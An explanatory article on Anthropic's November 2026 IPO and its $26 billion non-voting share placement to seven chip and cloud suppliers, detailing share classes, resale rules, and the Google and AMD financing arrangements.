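# Anthropic's $26 billion private share sale to its suppliers at its November 2026 IPO

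## How the private sale worked

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude models. In November 2026 it held the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record, listing its shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange. Alongside the public sale, it sold another $26.0 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies. Its closing announcement of 20 November (Anthropic, 2026) lists them as Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Broadcom, Google, Micron Technology, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners, an arm of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). All seven belong to groups that sell Anthropic computing capacity or make parts used to provide it. They paid $83 a share, the same price as public investors, for shares that generally carry no vote.

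The buyers and the suppliers overlap because Anthropic needs a great deal of compute, meaning chips, servers and data centre capacity, to train large AI models and answer users' requests. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times that of a year earlier, but made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, traces the swing to about $5 billion of compute that the company took on short-term contracts. Anthropic had also committed to spending $895.4 billion on compute in the years ahead.

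In late October, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic had raised $141 billion over its life and still held $131 billion of it. That was about 15% of what it had committed to spend. The bills fall due over many years and revenue can meet some of them, but Anthropic had an obvious reason to raise money while investors were willing to provide it.

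### The chips and who makes them

Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform a very large number of simple calculations at once. Their makers designed them for video games, and the same ability suits AI. Nvidia and AMD sell them. Google developed its own AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), with Broadcom, and Amazon has one called Trainium.

Anthropic uses all four. *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement*, an EconoTimes article (2026), describes how the company divides work among them according to price and performance. Anthropic owns little of this capacity. In the first nine months of 2026, most of it came from a handful of cloud companies and other suppliers under long-term hosting or lease contracts. The industry measures such deals by the electrical power the chips draw. The agreement with AMD, which SiliconANGLE covered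 in July in *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026), is for up to 2 gigawatts.

Micron and TSMC are a step further up the supply chain. TSMC manufactures chips that other companies design. Micron is one of only three makers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need beside them. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) notes in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* that Anthropic discussed both companies in the risk factors of its final IPO prospectus, dated 19 November.

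Google and Microsoft were already selling Claude, as well as supplying Anthropic, before they bought shares in the placement. Customers can reach Claude through Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services, and Anthropic pays each provider a fee. Sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces made up about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, down from 48 per cent a year earlier, according to EconoTimes.

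### Public offerings, private placements and notes

In an IPO, a company offers its shares to the general public for the first time. US law requires it to register the shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, by filing Form S-1. Most of the form is a prospectus, which describes the business, its finances and its risks. Investment banks, acting as underwriters, then present the company to large investors in a series of meetings called a roadshow, collect orders and agree on a price with the company. The underwriters buy the shares from the company at slightly less than that price and resell them at the full price. They keep the difference, called the underwriting discount, as their pay.

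A private placement skips most of this. The company sells shares only to buyers it has chosen, under an exemption from registration. In return, the buyers cannot immediately resell the shares on the stock market.

Notes are a third way Anthropic's suppliers have financed it. A note is a loan, and a convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares on terms fixed in advance. The holder of a convertible note can expect repayment if the company survives and a share of the gains if it prospers. The best-known example is Amazon's notes, which convert at about $3.37 a share. Notes can also let a borrower delay paying interest in cash. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes connected with Anthropic's chip rent on which unpaid interest compounds annually.

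The placement was simpler than any of these loans. Seven companies paid cash and received shares on the same day.

### From filing to closing

Anthropic first filed publicly on 26 October 2026. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had blanks for the price and the number of shares. An amendment at the start of November added the third-quarter results.

On 10 November, Anthropic (2026) opened its roadshow with an offer of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The same day, it filed a second amendment that named the seven buyers in the private placement and disclosed the $26.0 billion total. Public investors therefore knew about the placement for more than a week before they had to commit money. A third amendment, filed on 17 November, did not change the price range or the number of shares.

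On 18 November, the SEC declared the registration effective, and Anthropic (2026) set the offering price at $83, five dollars above the top of the range. It also enlarged the sale by 155 million shares, to 980 million. The company itself sold all the added shares, while existing stockholders sold the 23,648,646 shares they had originally offered. Trading began on 19 November under the symbol ANT, and both the IPO and the placement closed on 20 November.

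Demand explains the late changes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever*, cites a CNBC report, based on people familiar with the deal, that institutions had ordered about $400 billion of shares before pricing. That would be nearly five times the value of the 980 million shares, though investors who expect to receive only part of their order often ask for more than they want. The offering price was about 41 per cent above the price in Anthropic's last private funding round, in May.

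News reports gave two different values for Anthropic at $83 a share, and both are correct. Anthropic had 13,219,642,276 shares outstanding after the placement and the basic offering, worth about $1.10 trillion. Cape Fear Advisors also included every share that Anthropic might still have to issue, such as those for employees with stock options and for Amazon under its notes, and counted 18.1 billion shares, worth about $1.51 trillion. Ownership percentages below use the smaller count unless noted.

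### What each buyer paid

Google and Nvidia each put in $10.0 billion, together more than three quarters of the total. The figures in the table come from the final prospectus, via Cape Fear Advisors. The last column divides each purchase by the shares outstanding and excludes the much larger stake Google already held.

| Buyer | Amount paid | Class N shares received | Part of the company bought |
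|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion | 120,481,927 | 0.91% |
| Nvidia | $10.0 billion | 120,481,927 | 0.91% |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | 30,120,481 | 0.23% |
| Broadcom | $1.0 billion | 12,048,192 | 0.09% |
| Micron | $1.0 billion | 12,048,192 | 0.09% |
| Microsoft | $1.0 billion | 12,048,192 | 0.09% |
| TSMC Partners | $0.5 billion | 6,024,096 | 0.05% |
| **Total** | **$26.0 billion** | **313,253,007** | **2.37%** |

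Some of this money came through arrangements made before the sale. Google was using an option from an earlier financing agreement, and AMD's purchase counted towards a promise it had made in July.

Each buyer had agreed to spend a set dollar amount, and its number of shares was that amount divided by the share price, rounded down to a whole share. Nvidia's $10 billion divided by $83 gives 120,481,927.7, so the table shows 120,481,927 shares.

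Because the buyers paid a fixed $26.0 billion, a higher share price meant they received fewer shares. They would have received about 371.4 million shares at $70, the bottom of the roadshow range, and 351.4 million at the midpoint of $74. At the final price of $83 they received 313.3 million, about 38.1 million (nearly 11 per cent) fewer than they might have expected from the midpoint.

This design benefited Anthropic's other shareholders because the company sold fewer shares for its $26.0 billion. If the seven buyers had instead agreed to buy 351.4 million shares at any price, the rise to $83 would have increased their total cost to about $29.2 billion. Because they committed to dollar amounts, they knew how much they would spend but not how large a stake they would receive. Amazon's convertible notes, by contrast, convert into a set number of shares, so a higher price made Amazon's claim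 more valuable.

### Shares without votes

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and the placement is hard to understand without knowing at least three of them. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the rights of each.

Class A shares trade on Nasdaq and have one vote each. The seven companies bought Class N shares, which give the same claim on Anthropic's profits and assets but no vote, except where the law requires one. Most holders of Class N shares are business partners of Anthropic.

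The founders' control rests on a single Class F share, held by a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders set up. The share earns no dividend and gives no claim on assets, but it carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. That percentage stays the same however many other shares exist. If the Class A holders' total votes rose from 1,000 to 2,000, the Class F share's votes would rise from about 1,004 to about 2,008.

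The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, holds the Class T shares, which generally let it elect and remove a majority of the directors, so even this majority does not choose most of the board. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against stockholders' financial interests. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few limited matters. Like the Class F share, the T and E shares bring their holders no money.

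Issuing 313 million new Class N shares diluted other shareholders' economic stake, because the company's future profits are now divided among more shares. Including everything Anthropic sold in the IPO, the placement raised the number of shares outstanding from about 13.05 billion to about 13.37 billion. An investor with 100 million shares therefore owned 0.748 per cent of the company instead of 0.766 per cent. But the company also had $26.0 billion more in cash, and since the suppliers paid the public price, they got no discount at the other shareholders' expense.

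Class N shares have no vote on general matters, so every Class A holder and the founders kept the same voting weight on the day of the sale.

Class N shares generally convert into voting Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If all seven companies eventually sold everything they bought in the placement, that would add up to 313 million Class A votes. The founders would still have 50.1 per cent of the vote, so only the other Class A holders, who share the rest, would lose influence.

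### The terms of the deal

The seven buyers agreed to purchase shares "severally and not jointly", meaning each was responsible only for its own amount. If Micron had failed to pay its $1.0 billion, Anthropic could have pursued Micron for the money but could not have required Google to cover it.

The private sale was to close immediately after the IPO and depended on it, because the buyers had agreed to pay the offering price. The sale also needed the approval of Anthropic's existing stockholders, which the company had secured by the time of the final prospectus. The IPO did not depend on the private sale, and Anthropic told public investors that their purchase would go through even if the $26.0 billion never arrived. Anyone who bought at $83 because the suppliers were buying too was relying on seven contracts that could, in principle, have fallen through.

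Anthropic paid no underwriting discount on the placement shares. The discount on the public shares was $0.56122 each, or about 0.68 per cent of the price. Anthropic therefore saved about $175.8 million, assuming the banks would have charged the same rate to sell the 313,253,007 placement shares.

The buyers' shares are restricted securities, which means they are not registered for public sale and their owners must qualify for an exemption before selling them on the market. The shares are not subject to a lock-up, a contract in which shareholders of a newly listed company agree not to sell for a time so that heavy selling does not push down the price.

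### When the buyers can sell

Even without a lock-up, the suppliers may have to wait to sell their shares. The main legal route for selling restricted shares on the open market is an SEC regulation called Rule 144, which has its own waiting period.

According to the SEC staff guide *Revisions to Rules 144 and 145* (2017), restricted shares become eligible for resale six months after purchase if the company has been filing public reports under US securities law for at least 90 days. The wait is a year if the company does not file such reports. The six-month period applies to Anthropic because it came under the reporting rules with its IPO in mid-November 2026 and so passes the 90-day mark in February 2027, before the six months are up.

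On those terms, the seven suppliers can first sell under Rule 144 on about 20 May 2027, six months after the closing. For the next six months, they can sell only while Anthropic keeps its public reports current. That condition ends on about 20 November 2027. The guide is several years old, and any later change to the rule could move these dates.

Stricter limits apply to an affiliate, broadly a person or company that controls the issuer. After the same six months, an affiliate can sell only a limited volume at a time, must follow rules about the manner of sale, and must give notice of larger sales on a public SEC form. Nvidia seems unlikely to be an affiliate, because it holds less than 1 per cent of the company and has no votes. Google is a closer case because it held 13.4 per cent in total after the placement, but those shares also give it little control if they carry no vote.

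The contractual limits on other shareholders ended earlier, so Anthropic employees could sell shares on Nasdaq months before Nvidia could. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) lists these limits from the amendment of 10 November. Employees, former employees, consultants, and non-founder directors and officers could together sell up to 316 million shares from the first day of trading, subject to a cap of 10 per cent of the group's locked-up holdings. More restricted shares could be released 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the date of the prospectus, between mid-December and early February.

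The holding period still restricts the seven less than a typical lock-up would. Rule 144 is a safe harbour, meaning that a sale that meets its conditions is certain to be lawful, but there are other lawful ways to sell. One of the seven could sell its shares privately to another large investor before May 2027 if the deal met a different exemption, or sell them publicly if Anthropic registered them for resale. Lock-up agreements commonly forbid such private sales, and often forbid hedging, which is using other financial contracts to protect against a fall in the share price. The seven have made no such promise to Anthropic or its underwriters about these shares.

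### Adding up the money

Three totals for the deal circulated in November: $107.3 billion, $119.5 billion and about $117 billion. They differ in what they count.

The first appeared on the morning of 19 November. The public sale of 980 million shares at $83 each raised $81.3 billion, and Bloomberg added the $26.0 billion placement to reach $107.3 billion. Stanciuc observes that the listing was the largest on record even without the private money, ahead of SpaceX's IPO in June.

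The second total includes shares that the underwriters had not yet bought when those headlines appeared. Anthropic had given them a standard 30-day option to buy a further 147 million shares, equal to 15 per cent of the basic offering, at the offering price less their discount. Underwriters typically sell more shares than the basic offering contains. If the price then falls, they buy the surplus back in the market, which helps to support the price. If it rises, they exercise the option and get the shares from the company. Anthropic's shares rose on their first day, and by 20 November the underwriters had exercised the option in full, which added $12.2 billion.

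The third total is the amount Anthropic received. Existing stockholders received nearly $2.0 billion for the 23,648,646 shares they sold. The underwriters' discount on the company's own 1,103,351,354 public shares comes to roughly $0.6 billion, if the same rate applied to the option shares.

| Step | Shares | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Public sale before the underwriters' option | 980,000,000 | $81.3 billion |
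| Placement | 313,253,007 | $26.0 billion |
| **Headline total, 19 November** | **1,293,253,007** | **$107.3 billion** |
| Underwriters' option | 147,000,000 | $12.2 billion |
| **Total at closing, 20 November** | **1,440,253,007** | **$119.5 billion** |
| Less: shares of selling stockholders | 23,648,646 | $2.0 billion |
| Less: underwriting discount | | $0.6 billion |
| **Received by Anthropic, before other expenses** | | **about $117.0 billion** |

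Lawyers, accountants and filing fees take a little more, too little to change the rounded figure.

Ten days before the closing, Telecompaper's *Anthropic starts IPO roadshow, targets trillion-dollar market cap* put the direct proceeds to Anthropic at about $85 billion at the midpoint of the roadshow range, including the private placement. The suppliers' $26.0 billion would have been about 30 per cent of that. Their contribution was fixed, but the public sale grew in both price and size, so they ended up providing about 22 per cent of the money Anthropic raised.

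Mowshowitz had counted $131 billion in cash at Anthropic in October. The proceeds would raise that to about $248 billion, not counting what the company spent or earned in the meantime. That is a little over a quarter of the $895.4 billion it had committed to spend on compute.

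## Google: a $10 billion option in an earlier financing agreement

In the spring of 2026, Google agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $40 billion over several years. The agreement also gave Google an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the IPO, with any purchase counting toward that commitment. Google bought the full $10 billion in the November placement, reducing what Anthropic could request from it later by the same amount.

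### The promise of up to $40 billion

Google has invested in Anthropic since 2023, and its largest promise became public in April 2026. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google promised $10 billion immediately and up to $30 billion more if Anthropic reached certain milestones.

The promise is in a note purchase agreement that the two companies signed in March. Under such an agreement, an investor commits to lending a company money in the future by buying its notes, usually when the company asks for money and meets set conditions. Google's commitment is closer to a promise to invest, because the money normally ends up as shares. It remains an interest-free loan only where converting it would take Google's stake above an agreed limit.

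*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the main terms from the October prospectus. The first $10 billion bought Series G-2 preferred stock, non-voting shares that Anthropic issued while it was still private. Anthropic can request the conditional money until December 2030 if it meets conditions on its compute agreements with other companies and targets for its revenue over the preceding twelve months. If Anthropic misses the revenue targets, Google can defer the money tied to them.

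Anthropic said that it had historically exceeded the targets, but the public cannot check by how much because Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published agreement. Rijo, who reviewed the contracts attached to the October filing, found that Anthropic had also removed several of the prices at which notes convert into shares. SEC rules allow a company to leave out terms that it treats as confidential and that are not material, meaning not important enough to affect an investor's decision.

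The missing numbers matter more for the later years than for 2026. Anthropic's revenue reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, so targets the two companies agreed in March, before most of that growth, were probably easy to meet by the autumn. Targets for 2029 or 2030 could be much harder to meet if they rise steeply. The conditions also mean that Google could hold back its money just when Anthropic most wanted it, because a business that misses its revenue targets usually needs outside funds more than one that beats them.

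### Where the first conditional money went

By October, the conditional part of the promise had fallen from $30 billion to $20 billion. Anthropic had drawn none of that $20 billion by 30 June. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported a commitment of the same size in its filings. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Alphabet called the recipient only "a private company".

The missing $10 billion almost certainly went into Series H, the $65 billion funding round that Anthropic announced in May. Anthropic said the round included $15 billion that hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, had committed earlier, $5 billion of it from Amazon. The other $10 billion came from one or more other hyperscalers. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Raises at $965 Billion Valuation, Eclipsing OpenAI* (2026) reported that Google had contributed several billion dollars to the round under its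 existing commitment. Neither source gives Google's exact amount, but $10 billion would explain the whole fall from $30 billion to $20 billion.

On that reading, Google has now paid three quarters of what it promised:

| Step in 2026 | Google paid | Total paid | Conditional money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series G-2 shares, spring | $10 billion | $10 billion | $30 billion |
| Series H, May | $10 billion (inferred) | $20 billion | $20 billion |
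| Placement, November | $10 billion | $30 billion | $10 billion |

### How Google used its option

Anthropic decided when to request the conditional financing and had to meet its conditions, while Google decided whether to use the option. The option allowed Google to buy up to $10 billion of Class N shares in a private sale at the IPO price, but only if Anthropic went public.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) highlighted these terms on 26 October, the day of Anthropic's first public filing. The purchase was only a possibility at that point, and it was still only a possibility in the amendment of 2 November, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) reported. The amendment of 10 November listed Google among the seven buyers, so Google's decision became public in the eight days between the two amendments.

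The final prospectus, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, describes the purchase as Google's "exercise in full of its option". When the sale closed on 20 November, Google paid for its 120.5 million shares, and the financing Anthropic could still request fell from $20 billion to $10 billion.

If Google had bought only $4 billion of shares, the remaining financing would have been $16 billion. If it had bought none, Anthropic could still have asked for the full $20 billion, subject to the conditions. Google's total commitment was the same in every case, and the option only let it pay part of it earlier.

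Google's option guaranteed that it could buy $10 billion of stock at the same price the public paid. Most options instead fix a price in advance, so they become valuable when the market price rises above it. The guarantee was useful to Google because the public offering drew so many orders that a fund wanting $10 billion of stock could not count on getting it all.

### What each side gained

The sale gave Anthropic certainty, since it no longer has to wait for this money or meet the conditions on it (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). If revenue growth slowed sharply in 2028, Google might defer some of the remaining $10 billion, but it could not take back what it paid in November.

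The benefit was smaller than the headline suggests, though. Anthropic already had ample cash and was raising much more from the public, so it did not urgently need Google's $10 billion. It also gave up a source of money that it could have called on at any time in the next four years. Anthropic has compute bills to pay well into the 2030s, so the right to raise money in a bad year has some value, even with conditions attached. The option belonged to Google, so the exchange in November was Google's choice, a possibility Anthropic had accepted in March.

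Google could easily afford the purchase. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives Alphabet's third-quarter operating income as $40.58 billion, about four times what Google paid.

In return, Google's stake shrank less than it otherwise would have. Just before the IPO, Google held about 1,654 million shares, or about 13.8 per cent of Anthropic. The sale of new shares to the public alone would have cut that to about 12.8 per cent. With the placement, Google held 1,774,959,745 shares, or 13.4 per cent. The underwriters' option then diluted all shareholders slightly, leaving Google with about 13.3 per cent.

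At the offering price, the whole holding, all of it in Class N shares, was worth about $147 billion.

### What Google paid, then and now

Google paid $83 a share in November, the highest price of its three purchases in 2026. The main price in Series H was $58.90 a share, adjusted for the ten-for-one stock split in September.

The price of the Series G-2 shares can be estimated from Anthropic's valuations. Press reports in April put the valuation for Google's purchase at $350 billion, while Nolan gives $380 billion for the Series G round in February. The Series H price and $965 billion valuation imply about 16.4 billion shares, including those that Anthropic might still have to issue. Dividing the two earlier valuations by that number gives $21 and $23 a share. Anthropic had fewer shares at the time, so the real price was probably a little higher, perhaps $25.

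| Purchase of $10 billion | Price per share | Shares received |
|---|---|---|
| Series G-2, spring 2026 | about $25 (estimate) | about 400 million |
| Series H, May 2026 | $58.90 (if Google paid the main price) | about 170 million |
| Placement, November 2026 | $83.00 | 120 million |

The same amount of money bought less than a third as many shares in November as in the spring. Google took more risk in the spring, when nobody knew whether Anthropic would list or at what price. The three purchases account for roughly 690 million of Google's shares. The other 1.1 billion or so came from earlier investments, made when Anthropic was worth much less.

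Google's paper gains therefore come mostly from its older shares. It paid the same price for its November shares as investors in the IPO.

### The limit on Google's stake

Nolan, citing court documents, reported in June that Google held about 14 per cent of Anthropic and that its contracts set a hard cap of 15 per cent. The reported holding is consistent with the 13.8 per cent that Google held just before the new shares were sold. According to the prospectus, however, the limit is 14.99 per cent and Google can waive it, so it is not a hard cap. An investor may want such a limit to avoid trouble with competition authorities.

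The cap did not affect the placement, which left Google more than 1.5 percentage points below it. If the cap applies to all shares outstanding, Anthropic could issue Google about 269 million more shares before Google reached it. At $83 each, those shares would cost about $22 billion, more than twice the financing Google still has to provide.

A large fall in the share price could change that. Suppose Anthropic asks for the last $10 billion and the money converts into shares at the market price. At $83 a share, Google would receive about 120 million shares, well within the cap. Below about $37, it would be due more than 269 million, and unless Google waived the cap, the excess would remain an interest-free loan instead of converting into shares. Anthropic would then owe that debt when its shares had lost more than half their value. New shares issued to others, including those Amazon can still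 claim under its notes, would give Google more room under the cap.

### What Anthropic buys from Google

Anthropic is due to pay Google much more than Google is due to pay Anthropic. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google Cloud between April 2026 and July 2033, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The two companies signed this contract in March, the same month as the financing agreement, and amended it until October. The stated minimum was about $114.5 billion in the first public filing and rose by nearly $7 billion in a week.

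The contract has a true-up clause, which requires Anthropic to pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum. If Anthropic bought only $100 billion of services by July 2033, it would owe Google the other $21.3 billion, subject to certain adjustments and exceptions. Anthropic can end the contract early only if Google seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach.

Spread evenly, the minimum comes to about $16.5 billion a year. Google's $10 billion purchase in the placement would cover a little over seven months of that. The average quarterly payment would be about $4.1 billion, equal to 13 per cent of the $30.7 billion in revenue that Google Cloud reported for the third quarter of 2026, and about 4 per cent of Alphabet's total revenue. Actual payments will depend on when Google delivers the capacity. The contract gives Google a reliable claim on Anthropic, but payment still depends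 on Anthropic having the money when each bill arrives.

Google's profit from this is harder to estimate. Google Cloud made $11.1 billion of operating income in the quarter, about 36 cents for each dollar of revenue. Customers as large as Anthropic can usually negotiate lower prices, so Google's margin on Anthropic's business may well be lower.

Anthropic has agreed to buy more TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It estimates the cost at $125 billion to $150 billion, depending on prices, how much capacity arrives and how Anthropic deploys it. Google will receive only part of this sum because it is one of several providers. Broadcom is also involved in supplying TPUs, and Anthropic's Series H announcement mentioned agreements with Google and Broadcom for five gigawatts of capacity.

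Anthropic left this estimate out of its table of contractual commitments, so the $895.4 billion total that news reports quoted in November excludes an order that could be larger than the Google Cloud minimum.

An earlier news report had put Anthropic's commitment to Google Cloud at $200 billion over five years. Zinner could not establish whether that figure covered the same contracts as the prospectus. The minimum is well below $200 billion, but adding even the low estimate for the later TPU capacity brings the total to about $246 billion. That total covers a longer period, and some of the money would go to other companies.

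Google also supports Anthropic through a rent guarantee that requires no immediate payment. In December 2025, Hut 8, a data-centre developer, announced a 15-year lease worth about $7 billion at a site in Louisiana intended for Anthropic's computing. The tenant was Fluidstack, a cloud company, and Google agreed to cover the rent if Fluidstack did not pay. Such a guarantee makes it easier for the developer to borrow for construction, because lenders can rely on Google's finances as well as those of a much smaller tenant. If Anthropic ran into trouble, however, Google could lose revenue from its cloud contract, see its Anthropic shares fall in value and have to pay Fluidstack's rent, all at about the same time.

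### A seller of Claude and a rival to it

Google also earns a fee from Anthropic when other companies buy Claude through Google Cloud. Sales through the Google, Amazon and Microsoft cloud marketplaces grew from 11 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48 per cent in the first half of 2026. Google also buys Anthropic's models for its own use or products.

Google also develops Gemini, a family of models that competes directly with Claude. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users. Anthropic's prospectus describes Google as both a competitor and a cloud provider that the company depends on.

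Google loses less when a business chooses Claude over Gemini than when it chooses a model from a company in which Google has no stake. Google may still collect a marketplace fee, rent out the TPUs that run Claude and own 13 per cent of any profit Anthropic makes. It would usually prefer to sell Gemini, though, because it keeps all of that revenue.

If Google's Gemini won enough customers from Claude, Anthropic could miss the revenue targets in the financing agreement, and Google would then have the right to defer money to Anthropic. After the placement, that right can affect at most $10 billion, half as much as before. Zinner cautions that such contractual rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

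## AMD: $2.5 billion counted against a chip supply agreement

AMD, like Google, had promised Anthropic money before the IPO. In July 2026 it agreed to supply Anthropic with chips and to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as those chips went into use. The $2.5 billion AMD paid in the placement counted toward that commitment and was half of the maximum. Anthropic received it before the main chip deliveries began.

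### The July agreement

AMD is Nvidia's main rival in GPUs for AI. Under the agreement, which AMD announced on 22 July, Anthropic will use up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's MI450 series chips to train and run Claude. Deployment of the first gigawatt is due to begin in the first half of 2027. One gigawatt can power roughly 750,000 American homes, according to ARY News' *AMD Enters Major Deal with Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report.

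According to SiliconANGLE, the chips come in Helios racks, large cabinets that hold 72 GPUs each. AMD also supplies the racks' central processors, networking equipment and software, so it earns money on several parts of each rack.

The 2 gigawatts are a maximum, and AMD's announcement gives no minimum order, unlike Anthropic's contract with Google Cloud. BTW Media noted that the companies had not said where the equipment would go, and that some of it might belong to cloud providers. According to ARY News, The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic would put some of the chips in its own data centres and lease the rest of the capacity from cloud companies. For the leased capacity, the cloud company would normally buy the racks from AMD and recover the cost through Anthropic's rent.

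The Journal also reported that AMD was in talks to guarantee Anthropic's future data-centre leases, much as Google did for the site in Louisiana. AMD's announcement does not mention such a guarantee.

In the announcement, AMD committed to invest up to $5 billion "in the future", without listing the milestones or giving a price for the shares. According to Zinner, who read the final prospectus, the milestones concern both the delivery and the deployment of AMD's chips. BTW Media described the arrangement in July as an opportunity for AMD to invest, but the prospectus, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, states that the November purchase "will satisfy a portion of its commitment". Google, by contrast, was free not to use its option.

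### Paying ahead of the milestones

Under the July plan, AMD's money was to follow the chips. In the placement, the first half of the money came before them. When Anthropic named AMD as a buyer in November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists About $2.5 Billion AMD Stock Purchase* (2026) noted that the purchase fell within the $5 billion ceiling and did not raise it. The final prospectus says that the payment counts against the commitment "on a dollar-for-dollar basis".

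Suppose Anthropic has installed enough chips to unlock $1 billion. Under the July terms alone, AMD would have paid $1 billion by then. It has already paid $2.5 billion, $1.5 billion more than those terms required, so it owes nothing further. AMD would owe new cash only once the milestones have unlocked more than $2.5 billion. At $4 billion, it would owe another $1.5 billion.

| Total unlocked by milestones | AMD's total payments under the July terms alone | New cash after the placement | AMD's total payments, including the placement |
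|---|---|---|---|
| $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion | none | $2.5 billion |
| $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | none | $2.5 billion |
| $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion | $1.5 billion | $4.0 billion |
| $5.0 billion | $5.0 billion | $2.5 billion | $5.0 billion |

If Anthropic meets every milestone, AMD pays $5 billion under both the July terms and the new ones. If deployment stopped at the $1 billion mark, AMD would have paid $1 billion under the July terms, but under the new ones it would have paid $2.5 billion and would hold Anthropic shares that might be worth more or less than that.

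A stall might not be Anthropic's fault, since AMD could deliver late or a data centre could lack power. Under the original order, a late delivery by AMD could also have delayed AMD's payment to Anthropic, leaving Anthropic short of both chips and money. A late delivery can no longer delay the first $2.5 billion.

The amounts attached to each milestone may be uneven. If they were proportional to capacity, AMD would owe $2.5 billion for each gigawatt, and the placement would cover the first. AMD would then owe nothing more until racks for the second gigawatt began to arrive, and its announcement gives no date for those.

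Together, Google and AMD turned $12.5 billion of conditional financing into cash in November. That was nearly half of the placement.

### A third large customer

AMD received 30.1 million shares at $83 each. If it bought the remaining $2.5 billion of shares at the same price, it would own about 60 million, or less than half a per cent of Anthropic. The chip order is worth much more to AMD than that stake would be.

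AMD did not give a dollar value for the order in its announcement, but Reuters described it as tens of billions of dollars of servers. AMD's February agreement to supply 6 gigawatts of GPUs to Meta, the owner of Facebook, suggests how AMD would arrive at such a figure. AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, said the Meta deployment should bring in "significant double digit billions of dollars per gigawatt" (AMD 2026), which means at least $10 billion. If Anthropic pays similar prices and takes the full 2 gigawatts, AMD would sell at least $20 billion of equipment, four times the most it has promised to invest.

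AMD's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 56 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $20 billion of sales would leave about $11 billion to cover research, overheads and tax. The margin on this order could well be lower, because very large customers can negotiate lower prices and the memory in AI chips has become more expensive.

Having Anthropic as a customer also helps AMD's standing with other buyers. Morningstar's analyst note *AMD* calls Anthropic a welcome third leading AI customer, after OpenAI and Meta. Jacob Bourne of the research firm Emarketer told Reuters that each such customer win strengthens AMD's credibility as the number two to Nvidia.

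AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said on the company's August earnings call that its Helios racks could process up to 30 per cent more tokens per dollar than "the competition" when running finished models, according to AllMind's transcript, *Q2 2026 Advanced Micro Devices Inc Earnings Call* (2026). Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The figure is the manufacturer's best case, and results will vary with the model and the task.

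Companies that have tuned their models for one maker's GPUs must redo some of that work to run them well on another's. AMD and Anthropic therefore agreed to use Claude to adapt workloads to AMD's chips and to speed up development of ROCm, the software that lets programs run on those chips. AMD's engineers will also use Claude widely, which makes AMD a customer of Anthropic as well as a supplier.

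Anthropic already used an older AMD chip, the MI355X. Su said on AMD's November earnings call that one of Anthropic's engineers, working with Claude, had got its latest model running on a rack of those chips in a weekend. Her account comes from a Chinese translation of the call, 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). If moving models between chips this quickly becomes routine, AMD will find it easier to win customers from Nvidia, but Nvidia could win them back just as easily, and Anthropic could bargain harder with both.

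### When the racks arrive

AMD's public statements suggest that the project was on schedule at the time of the IPO. In August, Su said that Helios was in production and that the first shipments were due by the end of September, with larger volumes in the fourth quarter and in 2027. On 3 November she reported that AMD had begun shipping the chips in volume. Kovar (2026) reported in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* that Anthropic was among the customers that had "brought their first Helios racks online quickly".

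Anthropic was therefore running some Helios racks before it went public, although deployment of the first full gigawatt is not due to start until 2027. These early racks are probably a small part of the order. Even if they count towards a milestone, they bring in no new cash unless they unlock more than $2.5 billion.

AMD's customers plan to install roughly 3 gigawatts of its data-centre equipment in 2027. If Anthropic completed its first gigawatt that year, it would account for about a third of the total. An analyst on the November call asked whether customers would have the land and financing for so much equipment. Su replied that AMD had planned the expansion with them and knew which data centres the GPUs were going to.

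AMD's supply is also limited. Its management said demand exceeded what the company could produce, and that it was working with its own suppliers to get more wafers, memory and packaging (the step that joins finished chips together). Anthropic has to share the output with Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, all of which had also started using Helios.

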